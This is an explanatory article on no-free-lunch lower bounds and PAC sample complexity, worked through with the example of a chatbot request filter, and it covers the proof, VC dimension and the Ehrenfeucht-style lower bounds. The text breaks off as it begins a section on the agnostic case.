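# Sample-complexity no-free-lunch bounds: how much data a learning guarantee needs

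## Learning guarantees, distributions and sample size

Supervised machine learning uses cases that somebody has already labelled to build a rule for labelling new ones. The sample complexity of a learning task is the number of labelled cases a method needs to guarantee that its rule will be accurate. An upper bound on sample complexity is a number of cases that is certainly enough, and a lower bound is a number that is too small for any method. No-free-lunch bounds are very general lower bounds. For any learning method and any sample size below half the number of possible inputs, there is some task on which the method has a real chance of doing badly, although another method would do well on it. Some better-known theorems about averages over all possible tasks share the name but are different. The bounds matter for AI safety because a developer may want to promise in advance that a trained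 system will seldom do harm, and that promise has to rest on data, assumptions about the task, or both.

The theory of learning guarantees grew out of two lines of work. Around 1970, the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out when observed frequencies settle near the true probabilities for many events at once. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which classes of concepts a machine could provably learn in a feasible number of steps. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) combines both in one framework.

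### A filter with twenty features

Suppose a company wants a filter that marks requests to its chatbot as harmful or harmless. The filter's only input is the answers to 20 yes/no questions about a request, such as whether it mentions a weapon, asks for step-by-step instructions, or comes from a new account. Each request is therefore represented by a string of 20 yes/no features. The domain, X, is the set of all inputs the filter may have to label, which here is all 2^20 = 1,048,576 such strings. The label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A predictor is any function from X to these two labels, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible filters, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

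Some requests turn up far more often than others. The theory represents this by a distribution D, an unknown probability law over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. D covers labels as well as inputs because a request's 20 features may not determine whether it is harmful. A nurse and a poisoner can send requests that match on all 20, one harmless and the other harmful. If 30 per cent of the requests with a certain feature string are harmful, every filter is wrong on at least 30 per cent of them.

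The company collects a sample S of m labelled requests. The standard assumption is that these request-label pairs are drawn independently from the same distribution D, and that the requests the filter receives in use also come from D. This is a strong assumption, because users may change their wording once the filter starts blocking them. But without some link between the sample and later use, the company could not use the sample to predict how well the filter will work.

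The risk of a filter h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw:

L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

Tossing a fair coin for every request gives a risk of exactly 1/2, or chance level, whatever D is. Risk weights each mistake by how often it occurs, not by how much damage it does. If only 0.5 per cent of requests are harmful, a filter that lets everything through has a risk of just 0.005, even though it stops no harmful requests. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David extend the framework to other measures of loss, so a company could penalise a missed attack more heavily than a false alarm, but the arguments are easiest to follow with plain risk.

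A learner is any rule that takes a labelled sample and returns a predictor. The most obvious one, empirical risk minimization (ERM), returns a predictor with the fewest errors on the sample. Without restrictions on which predictors it can choose, ERM can fail completely. For example, a filter could store the sample, repeat the stored label whenever a stored input comes back, and mark everything else harmless. If equal inputs always carry equal labels, this filter makes no errors on the sample, so ERM may well choose it. But if all 1,048,576 inputs are equally likely and half of them are harmful, the filter still has a risk of about 0.4995 after 1,000 examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David introduce overfitting with the same kind of rule, applied to predicting which papayas are tasty.

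Their remedy is to restrict ERM to a set of predictors fixed beforehand, called the hypothesis class H. The class expresses what the company assumes about the task before seeing the data. For example, the company's engineers might write down 1,000 candidate filters based on their experience with other products. They must do this before reading the labelled requests, because otherwise they could include the memorizing filter.

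The realizable case assumes that at least one of the 1,000 filters in H has zero risk, so the learner only has to find it. The agnostic case drops that assumption and compares the learner with the best filter in H, whatever its risk. Given the nurse and the poisoner, the agnostic case is more believable. The realizable case is mathematically simpler, and it gives a stronger result when proving that learning can fail, because the learner fails even though H contains a perfect filter.

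### The PAC guarantee

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In the realizable case a learner A meets the PAC guarantee for a class H if there is a function m(ε, δ), giving a whole number for each ε and δ between 0 and 1, such that for every distribution D on which some member of H has zero risk, and every sample of at least m(ε, δ) independent draws from D,

P[L_D(A(S)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

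The agnostic version covers every distribution without exception, and replaces the condition inside the brackets by

L_D(A(S)) ≤ (lowest risk of any predictor in H) + ε.

The sample complexity of H is the smallest m(ε, δ) with which some learner meets the guarantee.

ε limits the filter's error on future requests. With ε = 0.01, the finished filter may mislabel one request in a hundred. δ limits the probability that an unrepresentative sample leads to a filter with a higher error than that. For example, all of the company's labelled requests might happen to be harmless, or the same request might appear repeatedly. With δ = 0.05, if a hundred companies each drew their own sample from D and trained their own filter, on average at most five would get a filter whose risk is above ε. In general, δ cannot be zero because a finite sample can always be unrepresentative, and ε cannot be zero because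 even a representative sample can miss rare requests.

Valiant's original definition was narrower and stricter. It used yes/no features, like those of the filter, and gave the learner only positive examples, though the learner could also query an "oracle" about inputs of its choice. The learned program could never answer yes when the correct answer was no. A single parameter h set both the allowed error and the allowed probability of failure to 1/h, though Valiant noted that two separate parameters would be more precise. The learner also had to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

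Later work separated the question of data from the question of computing time. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a general definition in which the learner need not be feasible or even computable. Upper bounds are weaker under this definition because the learner that attains one may be too slow to use, but a lower bound is stronger, since a guarantee that no function from samples to predictors can meet is also out of reach for any program, however fast the hardware.

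The guarantee fixes the sample size before the distribution, so a single number m(ε, δ) must work for every allowed D. The company sets its labelling budget before it knows who will write to the chatbot, and that budget must be enough whether the traffic turns out to be mostly homework or mostly attempted fraud. It is as if an opponent who knows the learner and the sample size then picks the worst distribution for that pair. Reversing the order of the quantifiers gives a much weaker guarantee, that for each distribution some sample size is enough. The company could not use that guarantee to set a budget because it does not know its distribution.

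Sutherland's course notes, *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (2025), give an argument for and an argument against requiring a guarantee to hold for every distribution. The designer controls the hypothesis class and the loss and can easily observe the sample size, and so can be sure that the guarantee applies to the problem at hand. However, the standard is extremely pessimistic, because a single difficult distribution, perhaps one that never occurs in practice, can raise the required sample size for everyone.

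The guarantee also applies to the learning procedure and is made before any data are collected. Measuring the risk of one finished filter on fresh requests is a separate task that needs much less data, because the filter has already been chosen.

### How many examples a finite class needs

In the realizable case, ERM meets the PAC guarantee for any finite class. To prove this, fix any distribution on which some filter in H is perfect. That filter makes no errors on the sample, so whatever ERM returns makes none either. Call a filter bad if its risk exceeds ε. ERM can return a bad filter only if at least one bad filter in H makes no errors on the sample.

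Take a single bad filter. It labels one random request correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so it labels all m correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There may be many bad filters, though never more than |H|, the size of the class. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities (this is the union bound), so the chance that any bad filter survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To bring this down to δ it is enough that

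m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The distribution no longer appears in the bound. It was used only to define a bad filter, so one sample size can work for every distribution.

For 1,000 candidate filters, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives (6.908 + 2.996)/0.01, which rounds up to 991 examples. A given bad filter has less than one chance in 20,000 of classifying all of them correctly. There are at most 1,000 bad filters, so the chance that any of them does so is less than one in 20, as required. If a company can afford only 500 labels, the formula guarantees a risk of at most about 0.02 at the same confidence.

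Under this bound, the sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε but only logarithmically with 1/δ and the number of candidates. Halving ε doubles the sample, whereas halving δ or doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 examples. A million candidates need about 1,680 examples. Suppose H instead contains every "and" rule over the 20 features, such as "harmful if the request mentions a weapon and asks for instructions and does not come from a verified account". Each feature can appear as a yes, appear as a no, or be left out, so with one further rule that marks nothing as harmful, H contains 3^20 + 1, or about 3.5 billion, filters. About 2,500 examples suffice for all of them, fewer than one for every 400 inputs in the domain.

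ERM does not have to check the 3.5 billion rules one by one. It can start with the rule that requires both a yes and a no on every feature, which no request satisfies, then go through the harmful examples and delete each requirement that an example violates. The result is the strictest "and" rule that every harmful example satisfies. If a perfect "and" rule exists, this one makes no errors on the sample. Valiant used the same procedure for a wider family of logical formulas.

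The agnostic case costs a good deal more. No filter need be perfect, so a single error no longer rules a candidate out, and the learner has to tell a filter that is wrong 10 per cent of the time from one that is wrong 11 per cent of the time by counting errors. Suppose the sample is large enough that every filter's error rate on it lies within ε/2 of its risk. The filter that ERM picks is then at most ε worse than the best in the class: its risk may be ε/2 higher than its error rate on the sample, and the best filter's error rate may be ε/2 higher than its risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a probability of at most 2e^(−mε²/2) that a particular filter strays by more than ε/2. Summing over the class as before, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David arrive at a sufficient sample of

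m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

With the same 1,000 candidates and the same ε and δ, that is about 212,000 examples, more than 200 times the realizable figure.

Both formulas give sufficient sample sizes, and the true sample complexity may be lower. The union bound adds up the chances of being misled by each bad filter and ignores the overlap when several survive the same sample. That overlap could be large, since 900 of the candidates might be near copies of one another. Counting also breaks down for infinite classes. A filter that adds up 20 weights and compares the total with a threshold has 21 real numbers to set. Stored at 64 bits each, they allow at most 2^1344 filters, for which the realizable formula gives about 93,500 examples. But that figure depends on the computer's number format, which can hardly determine how hard a task is to learn. A better measure of a class is its VC dimension,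 the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible way.

These sample sizes guarantee a good filter only if the class contains one. If all 1,000 candidates are poor, the agnostic guarantee ensures only a filter nearly as good as the best of them. To avoid assuming which filters are good, a company might let H contain all 2^1,048,576 of them. The realizable formula then gives a sample size of about 72.7 million, or about 69 examples for every input in the domain. For an infinite domain, it gives no finite sample size. The formula does not prove that so much data is necessary, because the union bound may be loose here and a learner other than ERM might need far fewer examples.

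Valiant's urn illustration gives some reason to doubt that, without a hypothesis class, a single learner can come with a guarantee for every distribution from a sample much smaller than the domain. An urn holds a very large number of marbles, and somebody wants to learn what types it contains from a small sample. If there are only ten types, about 2,900 draws are enough, with 99 per cent confidence, to find types that make up at least 99 per cent of the urn, whatever the proportions. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample gives hardly any information about the rest. A company that assumes nothing about harmful requests has to allow for the possibility that each of the million inputs is just as unrelated to the others.

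## The no-free-lunch bound and its proof

A company that assumes nothing about harmful requests might still hope for one very clever learner that finds a good filter from a modest sample, whatever its users send. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this a universal learner, and their Theorem 5.1 proves that none exists. Let A be any learner for a two-label task on a domain X, and let m be any sample size smaller than |X|/2. Then there is a distribution D over input-label pairs such that

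1. some predictor f has L_D(f) = 0, and
2. with probability at least 1/7 over a sample S of m independent draws from D, L_D(A(S)) ≥ 1/8.

Without the first condition, it would be easy to choose a distribution on which every learner fails. If half the requests with each feature string were harmful, for example, no filter could beat chance. Under D, the input determines the label, so a perfect filter exists. The second condition means that no learner given m examples can guarantee, for every distribution, a risk below 1/8 with a failure probability below 1/7.

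### The proof

The proof is easiest to follow as a contest in which the company announces its learner A and sample size m, and an opponent then chooses the distribution. The opponent picks any set C of 2m inputs from the domain and gives each one probability 1/(2m), so no other input ever appears. The opponent then chooses one of the T = 2^(2m) ways to label C. Each labelling f_i defines a distribution D_i, in which an input x is drawn uniformly from C and labelled f_i(x). Since f_i has zero risk under D_i, the first condition holds whichever labelling the opponent picks.

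Which labelling is bad depends on the learner A, which is arbitrary, so the proof averages A's expected risk over all T labellings instead of identifying a bad one. A maximum is never smaller than an average, so if the average is at least 1/4, some labelling has an expected risk of at least 1/4. This is an example of the probabilistic method, which Sutherland notes is often credited to Paul Erdős. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, uses the same method to prove a version of the theorem for a domain of exactly 2m inputs.

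To compute the average, we separate the inputs in the sample from their labels. Each of the (2m)^m possible sequences of m inputs from C is equally likely under every D_i, because the D_i differ only in their labels. We can therefore fix one sequence, average over the labellings, and then average over the sequences.

Any fixed sequence contains at most m different inputs, so at least m of the 2m inputs are unseen. For any unseen input v, we can pair each labelling with the one that differs from it only at v. Since v is not in the sample, both labellings in a pair give the learner the same training set, and the learner returns the same predictor for both. Its label for v is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the learner is wrong about v under exactly half of the T labellings.

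The same holds for every unseen input, and the unseen inputs make up at least half of C. The average risk is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, even if the learner makes no mistakes on inputs it has seen. This is true of every sequence, so it is also true on average over sequences, and

max_i E[L_{D_i}(A(S))] ≥ (1/T) Σ_i E[L_{D_i}(A(S))] ≥ 1/4.

The theorem is about the probability of a bad outcome, and what we have so far is an expected value. Let p be the probability that the risk exceeds 1/8 under the labelling just found. Risk is never more than 1, so the expected risk is at most p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/8. It is also at least 1/4, which gives

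p ≥ (1/4 − 1/8) / (1 − 1/8) = 1/7.

This step applies Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a non-negative quantity can be large, to 1 minus the risk. The same calculation works for thresholds other than 1/8. A threshold of 0.01 gives a probability of about 0.24, and a threshold of 0.2 gives 1/16.

The lower bound of 1/7 on the failure probability is loose because it comes from Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean. If the labelling is chosen at random, the learner errs on each unseen input independently with probability 1/2, and there are at least m unseen inputs. To keep the risk at 1/8 or less, the learner can make at most m/4 mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of so few mistakes is at most e^(−m/8). Some labelling is at least as bad as the average, so there is a distribution on which the learner's risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8).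 For m = 100, the probability that the risk is 1/8 or less on that distribution is below four in a million.

Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, checked the textbook proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from stated rules. The textbook leaves the final step from expectation to probability as an exercise, and Hirata writes it out. He also turns the pairing argument into a separate lemma: if a finite set splits into pairs and the values in each pair add up to k, the values over the whole set add up to k times half its size. The formal statement includes conditions that an informal reader would take for granted, such as a sample of at least one example and a learner regular enough for its risk to have a probability distribution. Its conclusion is very slightly stronger, with a risk strictly above 1/8.

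### Two examples from four inputs

The smallest interesting case is m = 2. Let C contain four inputs, each with probability 1/4. There are 16 ways to label them and 16 possible sequences of two draws. Four of the sequences draw the same input twice and leave three inputs unseen, while the other twelve leave two unseen. The average is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.25 unseen inputs out of four. A learner is wrong about each unseen input under half the labellings, so its average risk is at least 2.25/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.28.

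Consider three learners that all repeat the label of any input they have seen and differ only in how they treat the others. The first marks every unseen input harmless. The second looks at its two examples and gives unseen inputs the label that both share, or "harmless" if the labels differ. The third tosses a fair coin for each unseen input. Their expected risks depend on how many of the four inputs are really harmful:

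| Harmful inputs | Number of labellings | Default to harmless | Follow the majority | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.281 | 0.375 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.422 | 0.375 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.281 |
| Average over all 16 | | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

The opponent's best choice of labels depends on the learner. The first learner does worst when every input is harmful, which is about as simple as a pattern can be. The second makes no errors on that labelling and does worst when the labels are mixed. Even a distribution with a simple pattern can therefore be bad for a learner, as long as it contradicts the learner's assumptions about unseen inputs.

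The example also shows some slack in the figure of 1/4, which counts exactly m unseen inputs. Because a sample can contain the same input twice, the number unseen is usually higher. The page LORIA's *No free lunch theorems*, from a computer science laboratory in Nancy, gives the exact expression: with K equally likely inputs and m draws, some labelling has an expected risk of at least

½ (1 − 1/K)^m.

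For K = 4 and m = 2, this is the 0.281 in the table. When K = 2m, it equals 1/4 only for m = 1 and rises towards 0.303 as m grows.

### Random choices and computing power

The bound of 1/4 still holds if a company lets its learner make random choices, so that the opponent cannot predict which filter it will return. Once the outcomes of the coin tosses are fixed, the learner is deterministic and the pairing argument applies. Averaging over the tosses preserves the bound, and Sutherland states the theorem for randomized learners from the start. In the table, coin tossing lowers the worst case from 0.563 to 0.281, because every labelling is then equally bad and the opponent gains nothing from knowing the learner. Further randomness cannot lower it more, because 0.281 is also the average that no learner can beat.

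More computing power does not help either, because the proof applies to every learner, whatever its running time and whether or not it is computable. A learner that searched through every possible program would still receive the same training set under both labellings in a pair. That training set does not depend on the label of v, so no amount of processing can extract information about the label from it.

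Computability does matter for the opponent. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, uses a result he credits to Agarwal and colleagues (2020) that if a program can carry out the learner, a program can also find a labelling that defeats it. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) extends this to tasks with more than two labels and describes the search. The program goes through the labellings one at a time, trains the learner on every possible sample, computes the exact expected risk, and stops at the first labelling where the risk reaches 1/4, which the proof guarantees exists. With m = 2 this takes at most 16 × 16 = 256 training runs. With m = 10 the limit is already about 10^19, so for realistic sample sizes the search is possible only in principle. For a particular learner, a short argument may be enough to identify a labelling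 that defeats it, as it was for the learner that defaults to harmless.

### The bound for the twenty-feature filter

The filter with 20 yes/no features has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so the theorem applies to every sample size below 524,288. (The proof needs only 2m inputs, so it also covers 524,288 itself.) Whatever training method the company uses on a sample of that size, there is some traffic, with perfectly consistent labels, on which the method has at least a one in seven chance of producing a filter that mislabels at least an eighth of requests. Each additional feature doubles the threshold, which is about 537 million examples with 30 features and about 550 billion with 40.

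A company would usually have far fewer labels than half the domain, and then the bound is worse. Suppose the domain has at least km inputs for some whole number k ≥ 2. The opponent can use km inputs instead of 2m. The sample covers at most a fraction 1/k of them, and the learner is wrong about the rest half the time on average, so some distribution with a perfect predictor gives an expected risk of at least

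½ (1 − 1/k) = 1/2 − 1/(2k).

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set this as an exercise. The bound is again 1/4 for k = 2, rises to 0.45 for k = 10, and approaches chance level as k grows. The company's domain is more than 1,048 times the size of its sample of 1,000 labelled requests, so the bound is 0.4995, and in the worst case the labels barely help. On an infinite domain k can be arbitrarily large, so for any fixed sample size the opponent can bring the expected risk as close to 1/2 as desired.

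The risk can also remain high after the sample exceeds half the domain. If all 1,048,576 inputs are equally likely, the expression ½(1 − 1/K)^m gives an expected risk of at least 0.45 after 100,000 examples, 0.30 after 524,288 and 0.18 after 1,048,576, because many draws repeat already labelled inputs. If the company wants the guarantee used earlier, a risk of at most 0.01 with probability at least 0.95, the expected risk must be at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595 for every labelling. The expression does not fall that low until m reaches about 2.2 million, so without assumptions the company needs more than two labelled requests for every possible input. The 72.7 million from the formula for finite classes may be far more than necessary, but a few thousand are too few for any learner.

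This argument relies on the opponent's freedom to spread the inputs evenly. Real traffic is uneven, and a few thousand feature strings might account for nearly all of it. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes this point with Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If the company knows that the entropy is low, it can rule out the even distribution over a million inputs, and the original theorem no longer applies. But an even distribution over K inputs has an entropy of log K, so if the company knows only that the entropy of its traffic is at most log 2,000, the opponent can still pick any 2,000 strings and make them equally likely. By the same proof, 1,000 examples are then too few. Knowledge of this kind is easier to get than labels, because the company can look for it in its logs without asking anybody which requests were harmful.

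### Infinite domains

A large enough sample always exists on a finite domain, though it may be too large to collect, but no sample is large enough on an infinite one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive the corollary that the class of all functions from an infinite domain X to {0, 1} is not PAC learnable.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some learner A meets the PAC guarantee for this class, and let ε < 1/8 and δ < 1/7. Then there is a finite sample size m = m(ε, δ) that is enough for every distribution with a perfect predictor in the class. Since an infinite domain has more than 2m inputs, the theorem gives a distribution with a perfect predictor on which A's risk is at least 1/8 > ε with probability at least 1/7 > δ. The class contains every function, so it contains this predictor, and A therefore violates its guarantee at sample size m.

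The company therefore cannot get a guarantee without assumptions for a filter that reads the full text of requests of any length, although such a filter could in principle be much better than one that uses twenty yes/no questions, which discard most of a request. There are infinitely many possible texts, so no number of labelled examples is enough. A length limit makes the domain finite but does little to help, because there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters over an alphabet of 27 symbols.

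Gupta (2026), in *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, has used Lean, another proof assistant, to check the more general result that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The corollary is a special case because the class of all functions on an infinite domain can label arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) applies the no-free-lunch theorem to learning under side constraints. It proves that, for a class of unlimited capacity, no sample size independent of the distributions can ensure an error below 1/32 with a failure probability below 1/8.

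### What the theorem does not imply

In the theorem, the learner and the sample size m are fixed first, and the bad distribution depends on both. No single distribution with a perfect predictor f defeats every learner, because a learner that ignores its data and always returns f has zero risk there. A distribution that defeats a learner at one sample size may also fail to defeat it at a larger one, so a new distribution may be needed for each m. Whether one distribution can keep defeating the same learner as the sample grows needs separate treatment.

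A learner that happens to return f succeeds trivially, but more reasonable learners succeed too. Suppose the company's engineers had written down 1,000 candidate filters and f was among them. By the formula for finite classes, with ε = 1/8 and δ = 1/7, ERM over those candidates needs only 71 examples to get below the failure rate in the theorem. The theorem applies to this learner as well. For any sample size between 71 and 524,288, there is a distribution on which it fails, but the engineers' assumption is false there, because none of the 1,000 candidates is a perfect filter for that distribution.

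Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, quotes an early version of the idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam considered machines that predict how a sequence will continue. For any such machine, there is a regularity it cannot learn, such as each new bit being the opposite of the one the machine predicts. A second machine can learn this regularity and everything the first one can, so there is always a better machine. In the finite case, this kind of improvement isn't possible. In the table of 16 labellings, all three learners have the same average, and so would any other that repeats the labels it has seen. Such a learner can do better on one labelling only by doing worse on another.

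The theorem shows that at least one bad distribution exists, but it does not establish how often such distributions arise in practice, so it does not imply that learners usually fail. The proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, and does not assume that labellings are random in practice. Other no-free-lunch theorems do conclude with an average over all problems. Belot calls results like this one absolute because they do not depend on any assumption about how likely the various situations are. For the prediction of infinite sequences, he proves the stronger result that any method eventually gets every bit right for only countably many sequences and fails for uncountably many. Even this result only compares sizes among all conceivable sequences, most of which no one will ever have reason to predict.

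Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that how much the theorem matters in practice depends on which problems actually occur and how well they suit the learner. Sutherland passes on a story about a well-known machine learning theorist who, when some scientists asked for help, replied that because of the no-free-lunch theorem nothing he did could be of use, since he knew nothing about their field. This gets the theorem wrong. The scientists' problem was one particular distribution, and a standard method might have suited it very well. He just could not have guaranteed that it would before seeing any data and without asking the scientists anything.

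Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish the failure in the theorem from a more familiar one, in which a trained model does well on ordinary inputs but badly on unusual or maliciously designed ones. In the theorem, the requests that the filter misclassifies come from the same distribution as its training sample and are not rare, so the failure is easy to detect. If the filter's risk is 1/8 or more and the company tests it on 100 fresh labelled requests from the same traffic, the probability of seeing no errors is at most (7/8)^100, or less than two in a million.

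## The lower bound for a restricted class of hypotheses

In the no-free-lunch proof, the opponent can label 2m inputs in any way. If the company commits to a hypothesis class H and assumes that some filter in H is perfect, the opponent can use only labellings that a filter in H produces. The amount of data the company needs then depends mainly on how many inputs the opponent can still label in any way.

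### Shattering and the VC dimension

H shatters a set of inputs if it contains a predictor for every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension of H, written d, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. To show that the VC dimension equals d, one has to find a single set of size d that H shatters and prove that H shatters no set of size d + 1.

Suppose a filter gives each request a suspicion score and marks as harmful everything above a cut-off. The company can put the cut-off anywhere, so this class of threshold filters is infinite. A single request can be labelled either way by moving the cut-off. But if two requests have different scores, no cut-off marks the lower one harmful and the higher one harmless, so the VC dimension d is 1. Blumer and colleagues also work out the VC dimension of a more flexible class, which here would be the filters that flag up to s separate bands of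 scores. This class shatters 2s requests but not 2s + 1, because labels that alternate along the scores, starting and ending with harmful, would need s + 1 bands. Without a limit on the number of bands, the VC dimension is infinite.

A half-space is the set of inputs on one side of a straight boundary. A filter that adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold marks a half-space as harmful. With two numerical features, the boundary is a line. Three points that do not lie on one line can be labelled in all eight ways, but no four points can be labelled in all sixteen. If one of the four lies within the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from the other three. Otherwise the four form a quadrilateral, and no line separates the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other. So d = 3, and with n features d = n + 1.

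For yes/no features, one shattered set of that size consists of the request with no features and the n requests with exactly one feature each. The threshold determines the label of the first request, and each feature's weight can then give the request with only that feature either label. The linear filter with 20 features therefore has a VC dimension of 21, however many bits the computer uses to store a weight.

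The VC dimension is not always close to the number of adjustable quantities, as it is in these examples. The rules that mark a number x as harmful when sin(θx) is positive have one adjustable quantity, θ, and infinite VC dimension. A finite class needs at least 2^d members to shatter d inputs, so its VC dimension is at most log₂|H|. It may be far smaller, since a class of a million different cut-offs has VC dimension 1.

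### The earlier proof on a shattered set

If H shatters some set C of 2m inputs, it contains a perfect predictor for every labelling of C, so the no-free-lunch proof applies unchanged. A class of VC dimension d therefore needs more than about d/2 examples for any guarantee with ε < 1/8 and δ < 1/7. The original theorem is the special case in which H contains every predictor, so d is the size of the domain.

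If the VC dimension is infinite, H shatters a set of size 2m for every m, so no sample size is enough for a PAC guarantee for H as a whole. The filter with unlimited score bands is an example, even though its input is a single number and each of its rules is easy to state.

Blumer and colleagues proved the converse as well: every class of finite VC dimension is PAC learnable. The main reason is a counting fact, the Sauer–Shelah lemma. On m inputs, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d different labellings when m is at least d. On 10,000 requests, the linear filters with d = 21 produce at most about 10^65 labellings, out of about 10^3010 conceivable ones. The union bound can then run over labellings instead of predictors, so it also works for infinite classes. In the realizable case, any learner that returns a member of H with no errors on the sample meets the guarantee once

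m ≥ max{(4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)}.

Some badly behaved infinite classes are technical exceptions. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026), for which GPT-5.6 Sol produced first drafts of the proofs, gives a class with d = 1 and a learner that never contradicts its sample but still fails the PAC guarantee. Textbook theorems exclude such cases by assuming a measurability condition, which ensures the relevant events have well-defined probabilities.

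### Rare inputs and the factor 1/ε

The bound of d/2 does not change when the company asks for a smaller ε, although a filter that may err on one request in a thousand ought to need more data than one that may err on one in ten. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, added the missing factor by making most of the sample useless. They proved that for d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner needs at least

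m ≥ (d − 1)/(32ε)

examples.

The opponent takes a shattered set of d inputs and gives one of them, x₀, probability 1 − 8ε. The other k = d − 1 inputs share the remaining 8ε equally. The label of x₀ is fixed, and we can assume the learner knows it, so only the rare inputs can cause errors.

Consider first a sample that contains at most half of the rare inputs. At least k/2 of them are then unseen, and by the pairing argument the learner mislabels at least k/4 on average over all labellings. Each has probability 8ε/k, so the expected risk is at least 2ε. The risk cannot exceed 8ε, since the learner is right about x₀. If p is the probability that the risk is above ε, then

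2ε ≤ 8εp + ε(1 − p),

which gives p ≥ 1/7.

The last step is to show that such samples are common enough. With m = k/(32ε) draws, the expected number of rare draws is 8εm = k/4. Seeing more than half of the rare inputs would take at least twice that many. The probability of this is at most e^(−k/12) by a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a count of independent events far exceeds its expected value. The bound is largest for k = 1, where it is about 0.92. The sample therefore misses at least half of the rare inputs with probability at least about 0.08, which is more than 7δ when δ ≤ 1/100. Multiplying by 1/7 gives a failure probability above δ, so k/(32ε) examples are too few.

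Suppose the company replaces its 20 questions with a list of 1,000 words, and its filter adds up a weight for each word that appears in a request. The class then has d = 1,001, and for ε = 0.01 the bound is 1,000/0.32 = 3,125 examples. In the opponent's traffic, 92 per cent of requests contain none of the words, and each of the others contains exactly one. Each word appears in one of every 12,500 requests on average. A sample of 3,125 has about 250 requests with a listed word and covers about 220 different words. The learner has to guess for the remaining 780 and gets about half of them wrong, for a risk of about 0.031, three times the 0.01 that the company allows.

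Since 0.031 is well above 0.01, the true requirement must be higher than 3,125. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues note that a small change to the proof gives an expected risk of at least ε for any sample smaller than (d − 1)/(2eε), where e ≈ 2.718, though they did not try to find the best constant. One way to get this bound is to give the rare inputs a total probability of 2eε, or about 5.4ε, instead of 8ε. For the word filter, the bound is about 18,400 examples.

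The bound is also higher for more expressive rules. Suppose the company goes back to its 20 features but lets the filter flag requests that contain any of a chosen set of three-feature combinations, such as "weapon, instructions and new account". Ehrenfeucht and colleagues show that a class of this kind shatters the set of all requests with exactly three features, because each such request has a combination that can flag it without flagging the others. There are 1,140 of these requests, so the filter needs at least 3,559 examples at ε = 0.01. A single "and" rule over the same features has a VC dimension between 20 and 31, and about 2,500 examples are enough to learn it.

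The opponent adjusts the traffic to the company's target ε, so no single distribution has to meet the bound at every ε. For ε = 0.001, the listed words would appear in only 0.8 per cent of requests, and the bound would rise to 31,250 examples.

### What extra confidence costs

The bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues does not grow as δ shrinks. Blumer and colleagues had already proved a bound that does, of the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ). It does not depend on the richness of the class, which only needs to contain two filters that agree on an input x₀ and disagree on another input x₁. Suppose x₁ has a probability just above ε and x₀ has the rest. If x₁ does not appear in the sample, the learner gets the same data whichever filter is correct. A learner that makes no random choices will then be wrong about x₁ in one of the two cases, with a risk above ε. The sample misses x₁ with a probability of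 about (1 − ε)^m, which falls to δ only when m is about (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, that is 459 examples. Lowering the failure probability to one in a million raises the number to 1,375. Increasing confidence therefore takes few extra examples compared with enlarging the class, which increases the number in proportion to d. The argument needs the input x₀ because if the two filters disagreed everywhere, a single example would be enough to decide between them.

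A learner has to satisfy both bounds, and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. The sample complexity in the realizable case is therefore at least of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

### Why noise changes 1/ε to 1/ε²

In the agnostic case, the required sample size is on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². In *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016) explain the difference from the realizable case by measuring how much information one example carries.

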